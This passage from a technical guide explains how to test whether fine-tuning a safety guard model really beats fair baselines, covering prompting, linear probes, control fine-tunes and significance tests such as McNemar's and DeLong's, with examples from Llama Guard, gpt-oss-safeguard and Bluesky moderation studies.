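The internal test gives the model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if the model labels it correctly under every policy. This strict rule magnifies differences. With five policies and independent errors, accuracies of 32.5% and 46.3% would correspond to about 80% and 86% per policy, a gain of 6 points instead of 14. (OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so five is only an illustration.)

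On the two public test sets, the gains are 2.5 to 4.2 points. The report gives neither recall nor FPR for these tests, so the gains may be smaller still at a matched FPR. On ToxicChat, both safeguard models also score below gpt-5-thinking, a general model with an F1 of 81.0%. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a team with that much data should include such a classifier as a baseline.

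OpenAI also tested the safeguard models as chatbots, a use it advises against. On the harder of its two sets of harmful requests, each safeguard model gave safe answers less often than the model it was fine-tuned from in 9 of 11 categories. For the larger model, the score on requests that express an intent to self-harm fell from 0.950 to 0.864. OpenAI calls these drops minor degradations in certain categories, which seems to understate them. The drops don't affect the classification results, but they matter to a team that wants to use one model for both classification and chat.

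The original model can also beat the guard. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested two guards and the general models they came from on posts from the social network Bluesky. All four models received Bluesky's full moderation policy. These are the results on 1,000 random posts, with FPRs worked out from the published figures:

| | Recall | FPR | F1 |
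|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.83 | about 5% | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 4, derived from Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | about 6% | 0.24 |
| Mistral | 0.88 | about 8% | 0.35 |
| Shieldstral, derived from Mistral | 0.96 | about 33% | 0.13 |

Llama Guard 4 catches fewer harmful posts than Llama 4 Scout and raises slightly more false alarms, so a difference in thresholds can't explain the gap. The recall figures are all consistent with a total of only 24 harmful posts, of which Llama Guard 4 would have caught 12 and Llama 4 Scout 20. That is a small sample, but Llama Guard 4 also flagged more of a separate set of 1,000 harmless posts (4.5%, compared with 2.0% for Llama 4 Scout).

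Shieldstral's results are harder to interpret. It catches more harmful posts than Mistral but flags about four times as many harmless ones, so its low F1 could come from ranking posts less accurately by harm or just from a lower threshold for flagging.

Neither result proves that safety training is useless. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to judge conversations with chatbots, not social media posts. It also pruned Llama 4 Scout to a much smaller size before the safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fine-tuning.

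### A better prompt or a few examples

Rewriting the prompt takes far fewer resources than training, and the gains can be similar. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tests a system that drafts a detailed moderation policy from a short specification. Putting the detailed policy in the prompt raised average F1 on OpenAI's moderation data from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B, without any training. These gains of 2 to 4 points are about as large as the gpt-oss-safeguard gains on public data, although the models and test details differ.

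A new prompt can also change how readily a model flags posts, so the comparison still needs a matched FPR. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules to the policy, the share of random posts that models flagged fell by roughly half. They also replaced the detailed policy with ten example posts per label. For Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, recall then rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but the FPR rose from about 2% to about 5%, and F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

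The choice of examples also matters. Typical examples of each kind of violation worked better than the examples most similar to the post under review, which made models flag too many posts. The examples should come from the training split, so that the original model is given only labels that were also available for fine-tuning.

### How to choose the baseline's prompt

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* measures how much a prompted classifier's scores change with the prompt's wording. It tests seven models that read images and text, without changing their weights. Each model scores every input under 15 prompts, which all ask for "U" (unsafe) or "S" (safe) as the first token. Five prompts allow only the label, five allow a short explanation after it, and five allow a continuation in a set format. The score is the two-token softmax described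 earlier.

Across 15 prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B's AUC on 8,109 labelled images ranges from 0.432 to 0.779, but 14 of the prompts have AUCs of at least 0.721. The prompt with an AUC of 0.432 begins "Binary safety decision required" and allows an explanation in parentheses. It doesn't look obviously worse than the others. The model can't simply have swapped the two labels, because reversing the scores would raise the AUC only to 0.568. Gemma 3 also ranked images worse than chance with this prompt, with an AUC of 0.366.

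A careful evaluator could easily pick this prompt because it has the lowest log loss of the 15 on the labelled training images. It scores well because log loss mainly penalises confident mistakes. With this prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B got 58.7% of the images wrong, but only 29% of its mistakes had a confidence above 90%. With a typical prompt, it got about 31% wrong, and about 71% of those mistakes were that confident.

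Choosing the prompt by log loss would have made the baseline much too weak. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR on the training images, the prompt with the lowest log loss caught 3.5% of the harmful test images, while the prompt with the highest training recall at that FPR caught 33.7%. If a fine-tuned model caught 45%, the apparent gain would be 41.5 percentage points over the first prompt and 11.3 over the second.

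The baseline prompt should therefore be the one with the best validation result on the measure that the team will report, such as recall at 1% FPR. The team should fix this choice before scoring the test split, because choosing on that split would favour the baseline. The team can also report the range over all the prompts to show how much the gain depends on wording. Text classifiers may be less sensitive to wording than these image classifiers, but trying ten wordings to find out takes little compute.

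If the best prompt for the original model differs from the template used in fine-tuning, the original model should be run with both. The run with the training template isolates the effect of training, and the run with the best prompt shows how well the team could have done without training.

### Word counts and linear probes

A word-count classifier counts how often each word in a fixed vocabulary appears in a text, and adds up the counts with learned weights:

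$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is the number of times word $j$ appears in text $x$. Logistic regression learns the weights from the fine-tuned model's training split. This classifier ignores word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". If it performs nearly as well as the fine-tuned model, the test set probably has too few texts that require more than spotting words.

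The features should include punctuation and text length, because these can reveal where a text came from, as the final full stops did in the AdvBench and Alpaca example. A fixed list of banned keywords needs no training and is a useful second baseline if the organization already filters messages that way.

A linear probe on the original model's activations uses much more information. With 4,096 dimensions, it has 4,097 numbers to train, compared with about 262,000 for a single matrix in the earlier LoRA example. If the probe catches as many harmful texts as the fine-tuned model, the original model's activations already separated harmful from harmless texts, and that information was just poorly reflected in its verdicts. The team may then prefer to deploy the probe. The layer and the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights) can affect a probe's results a lot, so both need tuning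 on the validation split.

### Why an untrained output layer is a poor baseline

A team that adapts an encoder such as BERT usually adds an output layer with random weights. Before training, the classifier's scores are therefore noise, even if the encoder's activations contain all the information needed to recognise harm.

Such a layer has an average AUC of 0.5 over random weights. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the ranking of the texts, which turns an AUC of $A$ into $1 - A$, and the usual ways of drawing random weights make both versions equally likely.

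A simple model shows how misleading this baseline can be. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and vary equally in every direction, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average harmful and harmless activations are $4\sigma$ apart. A probe along the line between the two averages separates the average scores by $d = 4$ standard deviations. By the earlier formula, its AUC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.998.

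A random output layer measures the activations along a random direction instead. If that direction is at an angle $\theta$ to the best one, the separation is

$$d = 4\cos\theta$$

In 4,096 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ in size. The separation is then about 0.06, and the AUC is about 0.52 or 0.48, depending on the sign of $\cos\theta$.

A model with an untrained output layer is a poor baseline because its AUC depends on random weights. This is still true with real activations, which vary more in some directions than in others and so can move the AUC further from 0.5. A team that fine-tuned the whole model could therefore report that the AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.998, when training the output layer alone would have produced the same result. A much better baseline is the same model with only the output layer trained, which amounts to a linear probe on the final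 layer.

### A control fine-tune on different data

The fine-tuned model may beat the probe because it practised the answer format or saw more safety examples of any kind, rather than because of anything specific to the team's data. To test this, the team can run a control fine-tune, which trains the same original model for the same number of steps on different data, such as a public safety dataset.

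The control's learning rate, adapter settings and share of harmful examples should also match those of the fine-tuned model. If the control reaches a recall of 55% and the fine-tuned model 70%, the team's own data is the most likely source of the 15-point difference. Training on the team's texts with shuffled labels is a weaker control because it may damage the ranking that the original model already had, which would exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

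In 2023, Inan and colleagues ran a related comparison for Llama Guard, which is Llama 2 with a round of safety training. They trained both models in the same way on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the ToxicChat training data. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the data to perform about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it, which shows the value of that first round of safety training.

Inan and colleagues' comparison before any ToxicChat training is much less informative. Llama Guard had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.626. Llama 2 produced only malformed output, so they set its area to zero, although even random scores would do better. The two-token softmax would have given Llama 2 a score for every text, even when its output was malformed. Much of the apparent gain could come from learning to answer at all, as with an untrained output layer.

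### Other published models, and what has changed since Llama Guard

The main results for Llama Guard compare it with commercial moderation services. On its own test prompts, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.945, compared with 0.764 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.728 for Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments. Those prompts came from the same collection as Llama Guard's training data and were labelled under the same policy, while the services followed other policies. On OpenAI's moderation data, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's service scored 0.856. Llama Guard's large lead on its own data therefore partly reflects how well each system fits Meta's policy.

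Better prompting also improved Llama Guard without further training. Its result on OpenAI's data rose to 0.872 when the prompt included a description and two to four examples for each category.

Inan and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with GPT-4, which had not been trained on their policy. On Llama Guard's own test prompts, GPT-4 had a recall of 0.947 and a precision of 0.717, while Llama Guard had a recall of 0.864 and a precision of 0.880. If the test prompts had the same mix of labels as the full collection, the false positive rates were about 35% for GPT-4 and 11% for Llama Guard. Because the models balanced recall and precision differently, their F1 scores (0.816 for GPT-4 and 0.872 for Llama Guard) don't show which model ranked the prompts better.

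In 2023, the base model, before fine-tuning, couldn't produce a verdict in the right format. General models can now follow a written policy well enough to compete with fine-tuned guards. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards and prompted general models. On 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. The guard's advantage was speed, since it took 0.19 seconds per prompt and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72.

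A published guard model is a useful baseline for deciding whether to train a new one. It can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because it usually differs from the team's model in its starting weights, training data and policy. Its developers may also have trained it on the test data, which would make it look stronger than it is.

### Giving the baseline a fair chance

Careless treatment of the baselines can create a gain or hide one. Four things need to match:

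- **Policy text.** Llama Guard 4's F1 on the random Bluesky posts was 0.14 with its own harm categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. Every system should receive the same policy, but not necessarily in the same template. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark of guards that follow a supplied policy, puts the policy into each guard's own prompt format. The question also has to match the task. Waibl and colleagues asked general models to look for harm even in their tests of prompt injection, where none caught more than 69.2% of attacks. The two best dedicated detectors caught 92.1% and 95.6%. They acknowledge that a prompt about injection might narrow the gap.
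- **Label mapping.** Guards return different labels, and the evaluator has to convert them to "harmful" or "harmless", as *NExT-Guard* (2026) does for ShieldGemma's categories. Waibl and colleagues count Qwen3Guard's "controversial" as harmful. Counting it as harmless would lower both recall and the FPR, much like raising the threshold. If fine-tuning removes the third label, the mapping alone can create an apparent change.
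- **Truncation and failed outputs.** One set-up in *CourtGuard* (2026) cuts texts to 2,500 characters, then to 1,200 if the code can't parse the model's output. An original model that often gets the format wrong would therefore see less of many texts than its fine-tuned version. Leaving out failed outputs causes a different problem. If the original model gives a verdict on 800 of 1,000 harmful texts and flags 640, its recall is 80% without the failures but 64% if they count as misses.
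- **Tuning effort.** A team that tries twenty training configurations and only one prompt for the original model will overestimate what training added. Each system should get a similar number of attempts on the same validation split.

It is sometimes impossible to match these settings. When Inan and colleagues compared results for individual harm categories on data with an unfamiliar policy, they couldn't specify which category the commercial services should look for. So they left out harmful texts from other categories when scoring the services, but counted them as negatives for Llama Guard. They note that this may inflate the services' scores, and disclosing the possible bias is the right way to handle a mismatch that can't be removed.

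### What to record before training starts

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter guard model on its own users' messages. It has 9,000 labelled messages, with 6,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. It also has 10,000 harmless messages for setting thresholds. Before training starts, the team should record:

1. The exact version of the original model, the number format and the versions of the software.
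2. The identifiers of the messages in each split, with the number of harmful and harmless messages.
3. The policy text, the prompt template, the maximum length in tokens and which end of a long message the code cuts off.
4. The mapping from each possible output to "harmful" or "harmless", and the rule for outputs without a verdict.
5. The main measure, here recall on the test split at a threshold that flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless messages.
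6. The wording of ten prompts for the original model, the validation recall of each at that FPR, and the prompt chosen.
7. The number of attempts for each system, for example ten prompts for the original model, ten combinations of layer and regularization for the probe, and ten training configurations for the fine-tuned model.
8. The dataset and settings for the control fine-tune, and the name and version of the published guard.
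9. The original model's unrounded logit differences on every split, with the total probability of the two verdict tokens. Saving these now protects the comparison if a hosted model changes or disappears. The team shouldn't calculate any test results from them yet.
10. The smallest gain that would justify deployment, for example 5 points of recall over the strongest baseline.

The word-count classifier and the probe take little compute to train, so they are worth running on the validation split before fine-tuning. If the probe catches enough harmful messages at 1% FPR, the team may be able to skip fine-tuning.

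## Is the difference larger than chance?

Each recall figure comes from one sample of harmful prompts. Another sample from the same source would give a slightly different figure, and some samples would favour the fine-tuned model even if fine-tuning had not improved it. A significance test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the two models were equally good. By convention, a difference is called significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

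### McNemar's test

Suppose the original and fine-tuned models score the same 1,000 harmful prompts, each at a threshold fixed in advance for the same FPR. These are invented counts:

| | Original catches | Original misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned catches | 780 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned misses | 40 | 110 |

Recall rises from 82% to 85%. The models agree on 890 prompts, which therefore can't show which model is better. McNemar's test, published in 1947, uses only the 110 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and we'd expect about 55 on each side. With $b$ prompts caught only by the fine-tuned model and $c$ only by the original, the statistic is

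$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-40)^2}{110} = \frac{900}{110} \approx 8.2$$

and the p-value is about 0.004.

An unpaired test treats the two recalls as if they came from two separate samples of 1,000 prompts, and gives a p-value of about 0.07. It overestimates the uncertainty because much of the luck in a recall figure comes from which prompts are in the sample. A sample with many easy prompts raises both recalls, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect:

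$$\text{Var}(R_1 - R_0) = \text{Var}(R_1) + \text{Var}(R_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(R_1, R_0)$$

Here the covariance term cuts the standard error of the difference from 1.7 to 1.0 percentage points. Without pairing, each model would need its own sample of about 2,500 prompts to reach the same precision. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1, also uses a paired test, McNemar's, because pairing controls for the difficulty of each item.

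The paired 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 1.0 to 5.0 points. Training almost certainly helped, but a team that had set 5 points as its minimum gain for deployment has little evidence that the gain is that large. A p-value alone wouldn't show this, so it's better to report the difference and its interval as well, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends.

The chi-squared approximation is rough when there are few disagreements, whereas an exact test calculates the coin-toss probability directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, where a new method corrects eight of the old method's errors but gets one item wrong that the old method got right. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 in nine fair tosses is 20/512, or 0.039. The software library *evalci* (2026) switches to the exact test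 when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a "mid-p" version of the test because the exact version is overly conservative. The mid-p version gives the probability of the observed split half weight, so the p-value here is 11/512, or 0.021. With 110 disagreements the choice hardly matters, because the exact p-value is 0.005 and the mid-p value is 0.004.

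It's worth running McNemar's test on the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones, to see whether the false alarm rate changed by more than chance would explain. The test treats both thresholds as fixed, so it doesn't account for any error in setting them.

### DeLong's test for two AUCs

McNemar's test applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. For comparing two AUCs on the same texts, the usual choice is a test that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988. It calculates how much each text contributes to each AUC and estimates the standard error from the spread of these contributions.

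The ten-text example is small enough to do by hand. Assume that the earlier table lists the texts in the same order for both models. A harmful text's contribution is the share of harmless texts it outscores, and a harmless text's contribution is the share of harmful texts that outscore it:

| Text | Original | Fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
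| Harmful 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harmful 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmless 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The rest takes three steps:

1. Average the differences within either class. Both averages are 0.16, which is the gain in AUC from 0.76 to 0.92.
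2. Calculate the sample variance of the differences in each class, divide it by the number of texts in that class, and add the two results. Both variances are 0.028, so the sum is 0.028/5 + 0.028/5 = 0.0112.
3. Divide the gain by the square root of that sum and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

$$z = \frac{0.92 - 0.76}{\sqrt{0.0112}} \approx 1.51$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.13. Most software gets the same result by calculating the variance of the difference from the two AUCs' variances and their covariance: 0.0272 + 0.0088 − 2 × 0.0124 = 0.0112. An unpaired test leaves out the covariance, which raises the p-value to 0.40.

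Ten texts are far too few for the normal approximation, but it soon becomes accurate as the number of texts grows. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* (Chen, Samuelson and colleagues, 2013) simulated pairs of fixed models with equal AUCs on 100 to 300 test cases. At a significance level of 5%, DeLong's test wrongly found a difference in 4.4% to 5.4% of trials.

### The dispute over nested models

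DeLong's test has a bad reputation among some statisticians because of a different use of it. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* (Vickers, Cronin and Begg, 2011) looks at medical studies that add a new predictor, such as a blood marker, to an existing model. The old model is "nested" in the new one because it is the new model with the added predictor's weight set to zero. The studies often found that the new predictor was significant in the regression but the gain in AUC wasn't. In one, body mass index helped to predict high-grade prostate cancer (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUC from 0.718 to 0.725 wasn't significant (p = 0.6).

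Vickers and colleagues simulated 500 patients with two predictors, fitted logistic regressions with and without the second predictor, and compared their AUCs on the same patients. They repeated this 2,000 times per setting. When the second predictor was useless, DeLong's test found a difference in at most 0.6% of trials instead of the intended 5%. When it was useful, the test often missed it. In one setting, DeLong's test detected the second predictor in 36% of trials, while the likelihood-ratio test, a standard test of a regression weight, detected it in 91%. They concluded that comparing AUCs has "vastly inferior statistical properties".

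Chen and colleagues replied that these simulations misuse the test. The test assumes that both models are fixed after training and scored on data independent of their training data. In the simulations, every trial fitted new models and scored them on their own training data.

They also argue that the two tests have different null hypotheses. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether the new predictor adds any information, which would raise the AUC of a model with unlimited training data. DeLong's test checks whether two particular trained models have the same AUC. A useful predictor can fail to improve a model trained on little data, so the tests can give different results without either being wrong.

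The reply seems correct, and the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Vickers and colleagues accept that DeLong's test is valid for comparing two diagnostic markers, and they say that ROC curves for nested models need independent or cross-validated data. They were objecting to how medical researchers were using the test.

Chen and colleagues' defense of DeLong's test normally covers a fine-tuned classifier. The test is valid if the test split played no part in training or tuning, because both models are fixed by the time they score it. This holds even for a LoRA model, which is nested in the sense that setting the adapter to zero gives back the original.

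Scoring the two models on the fine-tuning data would break this condition, and the error would probably be in the opposite direction from the one Vickers and colleagues found. In their simulations, both models had been trained on the data used to score them, so both AUCs were too high. Here, only the fine-tuned model would have been trained on those texts, so the test would tend to show an improvement where there was none.

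### The paired bootstrap

There is no equally simple formula for recall at a fixed FPR, F1 or the area under the precision–recall curve. The bootstrap handles all of them by imitating the drawing of new test sets. The R package *pROC* uses it to compare full and partial AUCs, and the procedure is the same for other measures:

1. Draw texts at random from the test split, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one. Some texts will appear several times and others not at all.
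2. Calculate the measure for both models on this same set of texts, and record the difference.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, the default in *pROC*.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as a confidence interval.

Drawing a separate set for each model would lose the benefit of pairing. *pROC* calculates a z-score from the standard deviation of the differences instead of using their middle 95%. The two methods usually lead to much the same conclusion.

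By default, *pROC* draws harmful and harmless texts separately, so every new set has as many of each as the original test set. This makes sense when the evaluator chose the mix, as in most benchmarks. If the test split is a random sample of live traffic, the share of harmful texts also depends partly on chance, so for F1 and the precision–recall area it's better to draw from all the texts together.

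Recall at a fixed FPR raises a further question, which is whether to set the threshold again in every resample. It depends on where the threshold came from and what the team wants to know:

- If the evaluator read the threshold off the test split's own ROC curve, each resample needs a new one. The harmless texts in the split determined the threshold, and a different sample would have moved it.
- If the threshold came from a separate set of harmless texts and the team will deploy exactly that threshold, it should stay fixed. The interval then describes the two filters as they will run.
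- If the threshold came from a separate set but the claim is about recall at 1% FPR in general, each resample should also redraw the separate set and set both models' thresholds again.

The third case can widen the interval a lot when the separate set is small. In the two-normal model with an AUC of 0.98, uncertainty in the threshold would make recall range from 46% to 84% if the threshold were set on 250 harmless texts, and from 72% to 77% if it were set on 10,000. The bootstrap is also unreliable with 250 texts, because two or three high-scoring ones determine every threshold.

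### Related prompts

All these tests assume that the texts are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption because they include, for instance, ten paraphrases of one request, or one request with many jailbreak suffixes.

Suppose the 1,000 harmful prompts in the McNemar example are 100 requests with ten paraphrases each, and each model gives the same verdict on all ten paraphrases of a request. The 70 and 40 disagreements then come from seven and four requests. A 7–4 split has an exact p-value of 0.55, compared with about 0.004 for the naive test, which treats all the prompts as independent.

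Paraphrases rarely agree that perfectly. If groups have $m$ prompts each and the differences between the two models have a correlation of $\rho$ within a group, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten paraphrases and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. Dividing the McNemar statistic by this factor lowers it from 8.2 to about 2.2 and raises the p-value to 0.14.

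The simplest fix is to draw whole groups of prompts in the bootstrap instead of single prompts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error in the McNemar example were twice the calculated one, the p-value would be 0.15.

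There is also a version of McNemar's test for groups, by Durkalski and colleagues. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* uses it because each patient and relative answered several questions. For group $k$ with $n_k$ prompts, of which the fine-tuned model alone catches $b_k$ and the original alone catches $c_k$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}$$

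For the 100 requests, this gives (7 − 4)² / 11, or about 0.8.

Two prompts can belong to the same group if they share anything that makes their verdicts more alike, such as a user, conversation or template. When several groupings are possible, the largest groups give the most cautious result.

### Would another training run do as well?

A statistical test on one checkpoint (one saved version of the trained weights) accounts only for chance in the selection of test examples. Training is also random, because the seed determines the order of the training examples and the adapter's starting weights. Two runs that differ only in the seed can therefore produce models with different recalls.

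Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 five times on the same 480 labelled items, changing only the seed. On a test set with 573 unsafe items, recall ranged from 0.803 (113 missed) to 0.852 (85 missed), a gap of 28 items. The worst and best runs disagreed on at most 113 + 85 = 198 unsafe items, so McNemar's statistic is at least 28² / 198, or about 4.0, and the p-value is below 0.05 however the misses overlapped.

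Picking the best and worst of five runs exaggerates the significance of the gap, and part of the gap may be a shift in scores, because the runs also differed in their false positives. The two models may well still differ in recall, but that difference would come from the seed. When each of two training methods gets only one run, it is easy to mistake a difference caused by the seed for one caused by the method.

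A team deploying one particular checkpoint needs a test on that checkpoint. If it plans to retrain every month, or wants to claim that its data or method works, it has to repeat the training. Suppose training with five different seeds changes recall by +3, +5, +1, +4 and −1 points. The average gain is 2.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.4, and a t-interval for the average runs from −0.6 to 5.4. The first run could have had a p-value of 0.004, as in the McNemar example, but these five runs don't show that the method helps on average.

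That interval still leaves out two sources of chance variation. All five models were tested on the same prompts, so an unrepresentative test split would affect them all. They were also trained on the same labelled examples, and a different sample might have produced better or worse models. Chen and colleagues point out that DeLong's test isn't suitable for measuring variation between rounds of retraining.

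Guards that reason before giving a verdict also add noise at scoring time, as the changing verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard showed. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this scoring noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, and reduces the scoring noise by averaging several answers to each question. A guard scored from its logits has almost no scoring noise. An easy way to check is to run the original model through the whole pipeline twice and compare the results.

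Extra runs help only if they are independent. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 504 configurations of language models fine-tuned to predict dementia, but these came from only 72 trained models, each with seven ways of generating the output. The paper compared two base models using a paired t-test on 252 pairs and got a p-value of 0.035. That result is doubtful because there were only 36 pairs of trained models. The paper's main finding is that training models to write a rationale before the label lowered the average AUC from 0.734 to about 0.60, a drop much too large to be affected by how the runs are counted.

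### Cross-validation and the 97%

A team with few labelled examples may prefer ten-fold cross-validation to a single test split. The team divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been the test set once. Doing this for two methods gives ten pairs of results, but a paired t-test may not be a reliable way to compare them.

The ten results aren't independent, though. Any two of the ten training sets share eight of their nine parts, and each part is used for testing in one round and for training in the other nine. A t-test that doesn't account for this overlap underestimates the uncertainty.

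In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) checked how common the error is. They searched for studies published from June 2020 to June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, and found 1,875 that compared model performance. More than half didn't clearly report any test or confidence interval. After further exclusions, mostly for unclear methods or tests that didn't use results from individual folds, 210 studies remained, and 204 of them (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent. The share was about as high in journals with strict policies on statistics and data sharing.

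The 97% applies only to studies that used fold-level tests and described them clearly. Confirmed errors make up 11% of all 1,875 comparisons, and nobody can tell how many of the studies with vaguer descriptions made the same mistake.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how often this error produces false positives. They made two copies of a dataset and randomly scrambled the same proportion of labels in each. The same algorithm trained on either copy should do equally well on average, so a valid test should show a significant difference at most 5% of the time. The usual tests showed a significant difference in about 19% of cases after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and in 77% after 30 rounds. DeLong's test, applied to the pooled predictions on one of the datasets, had false positive rates of 21% and 77%.

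This doesn't contradict the simulations by Chen and colleagues, which used fixed models and independent test data. Cross-validation trains new models in every fold and tests a claim about the training method rather than any one model. The problem doesn't arise for a fine-tuned classifier with a separate test split.

### Several comparisons at once

Comparing the fine-tuned model with each of the baselines listed earlier takes six tests. If none of the baselines truly differed from the fine-tuned model and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Tests on shared prompts aren't independent, which usually lowers this figure but leaves it well above 5%.

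Holm's correction keeps the overall chance of a false finding at 5% or less. For $m$ comparisons, it multiplies the smallest p-value by $m$, the next smallest by $m-1$, and so on, leaving the largest unchanged. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. A difference is significant if its corrected p-value is below 0.05.

Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, offer a design that a safety team could copy. They trained a baseline on breast-screening images from one Canadian province. They then trained three more models with extra cancer images from other datasets, keeping everything else the same. All four models scored the same test images, and each of the three was compared with the baseline by DeLong's test:

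| Extra training images | AUC | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.737 | – |
| Chinese dataset | 0.644 | 0.015 |
| Digitised film dataset | 0.640 | 0.005 |
| Both | 0.620 | below 0.001 |

The middle p-value must have been 0.0025 before correction, and the largest was already 0.015. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues chose AUC as their one main measure and reported recall, at a single threshold taken from the baseline, as a secondary result.

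The test counts the four images from each examination as independent, even though they show the same patient. The paper acknowledges that this makes the p-values too low. The effect could be large, because the whole dataset has only 149 suspicious examinations, and the fifth used for testing would have about 30. A bootstrap that resampled whole patients would have accounted for the dependence between images.

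The team needs to correct for multiple comparisons if it will report whichever ones turn out significant, including comparisons across harm categories, FPRs and measures. Naming one main measure before training avoids most of this problem. If the fine-tuned model must beat all six baselines to be deployed, each of those tests can use the ordinary 5% level without correction, because a single failure stops deployment.

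Holm's correction also can't fix a comparison between models that were chosen for their test results. Su and colleagues used DeLong's test to compare the best configuration of each base model. The AUCs were 0.849 and 0.839, and the p-value was 0.235. They had picked both configurations using the same 853 test cases, so neither model was independent of the test data (a problem discussed in the next section).

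### An acceptance test with a margin

Sometimes a team only needs to show that the new model is good enough to replace the old one, not that it's better. The team can then set a reference and a tolerance in advance, and accept any model that falls within that tolerance of the reference.

Sandoval and Topcu used such a rule for a filter built on Llama Guard 3. The filter initially had a recall of 0.8105 and an over-block rate (their term for the FPR) of 0.0192. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points on each, a replacement needed a recall of at least 0.7605 and an over-block rate of at most 0.0692. After they added disinformation prompts to the traffic, retraining the small probe that corrects the guard's verdicts was not enough to meet this standard, so they turned to the fine-tuning on 480 labels with five seeds.

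They applied the rule on two test sets, one with 2,820 items and one with 300:

| | Recall, 2,820 items | Over-block, 2,820 items | Result, 2,820 items | Result, 300 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 0.764 | 0.047 | pass | fail |
| Original guard with probe | 0.784 | 0.033 | pass | fail |
| Fine-tuned guard | 0.803–0.852 | 0.065–0.085 | 4 of 5 seeds fail | 4 of 5 seeds pass |
| Fine-tuned guard with probe | 0.792 | 0.033 | 5 of 5 pass | 4 of 5 pass |

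The fine-tuned guard caught more harmful items, but it didn't pass on its own because four of its five versions blocked too many harmless items on the larger set. It passed only with a newly fitted probe to correct its verdicts.

The 300-item set has only 47 unsafe items. The original guard with its probe caught 35 of them and needed 36 to pass. Each unsafe item is worth 2.1 points of recall, and the standard error is about 6 points, which is larger than the tolerance. The original guard passed on the larger set. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the smaller set's size caused the failure that triggered the fine-tuning, and that the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

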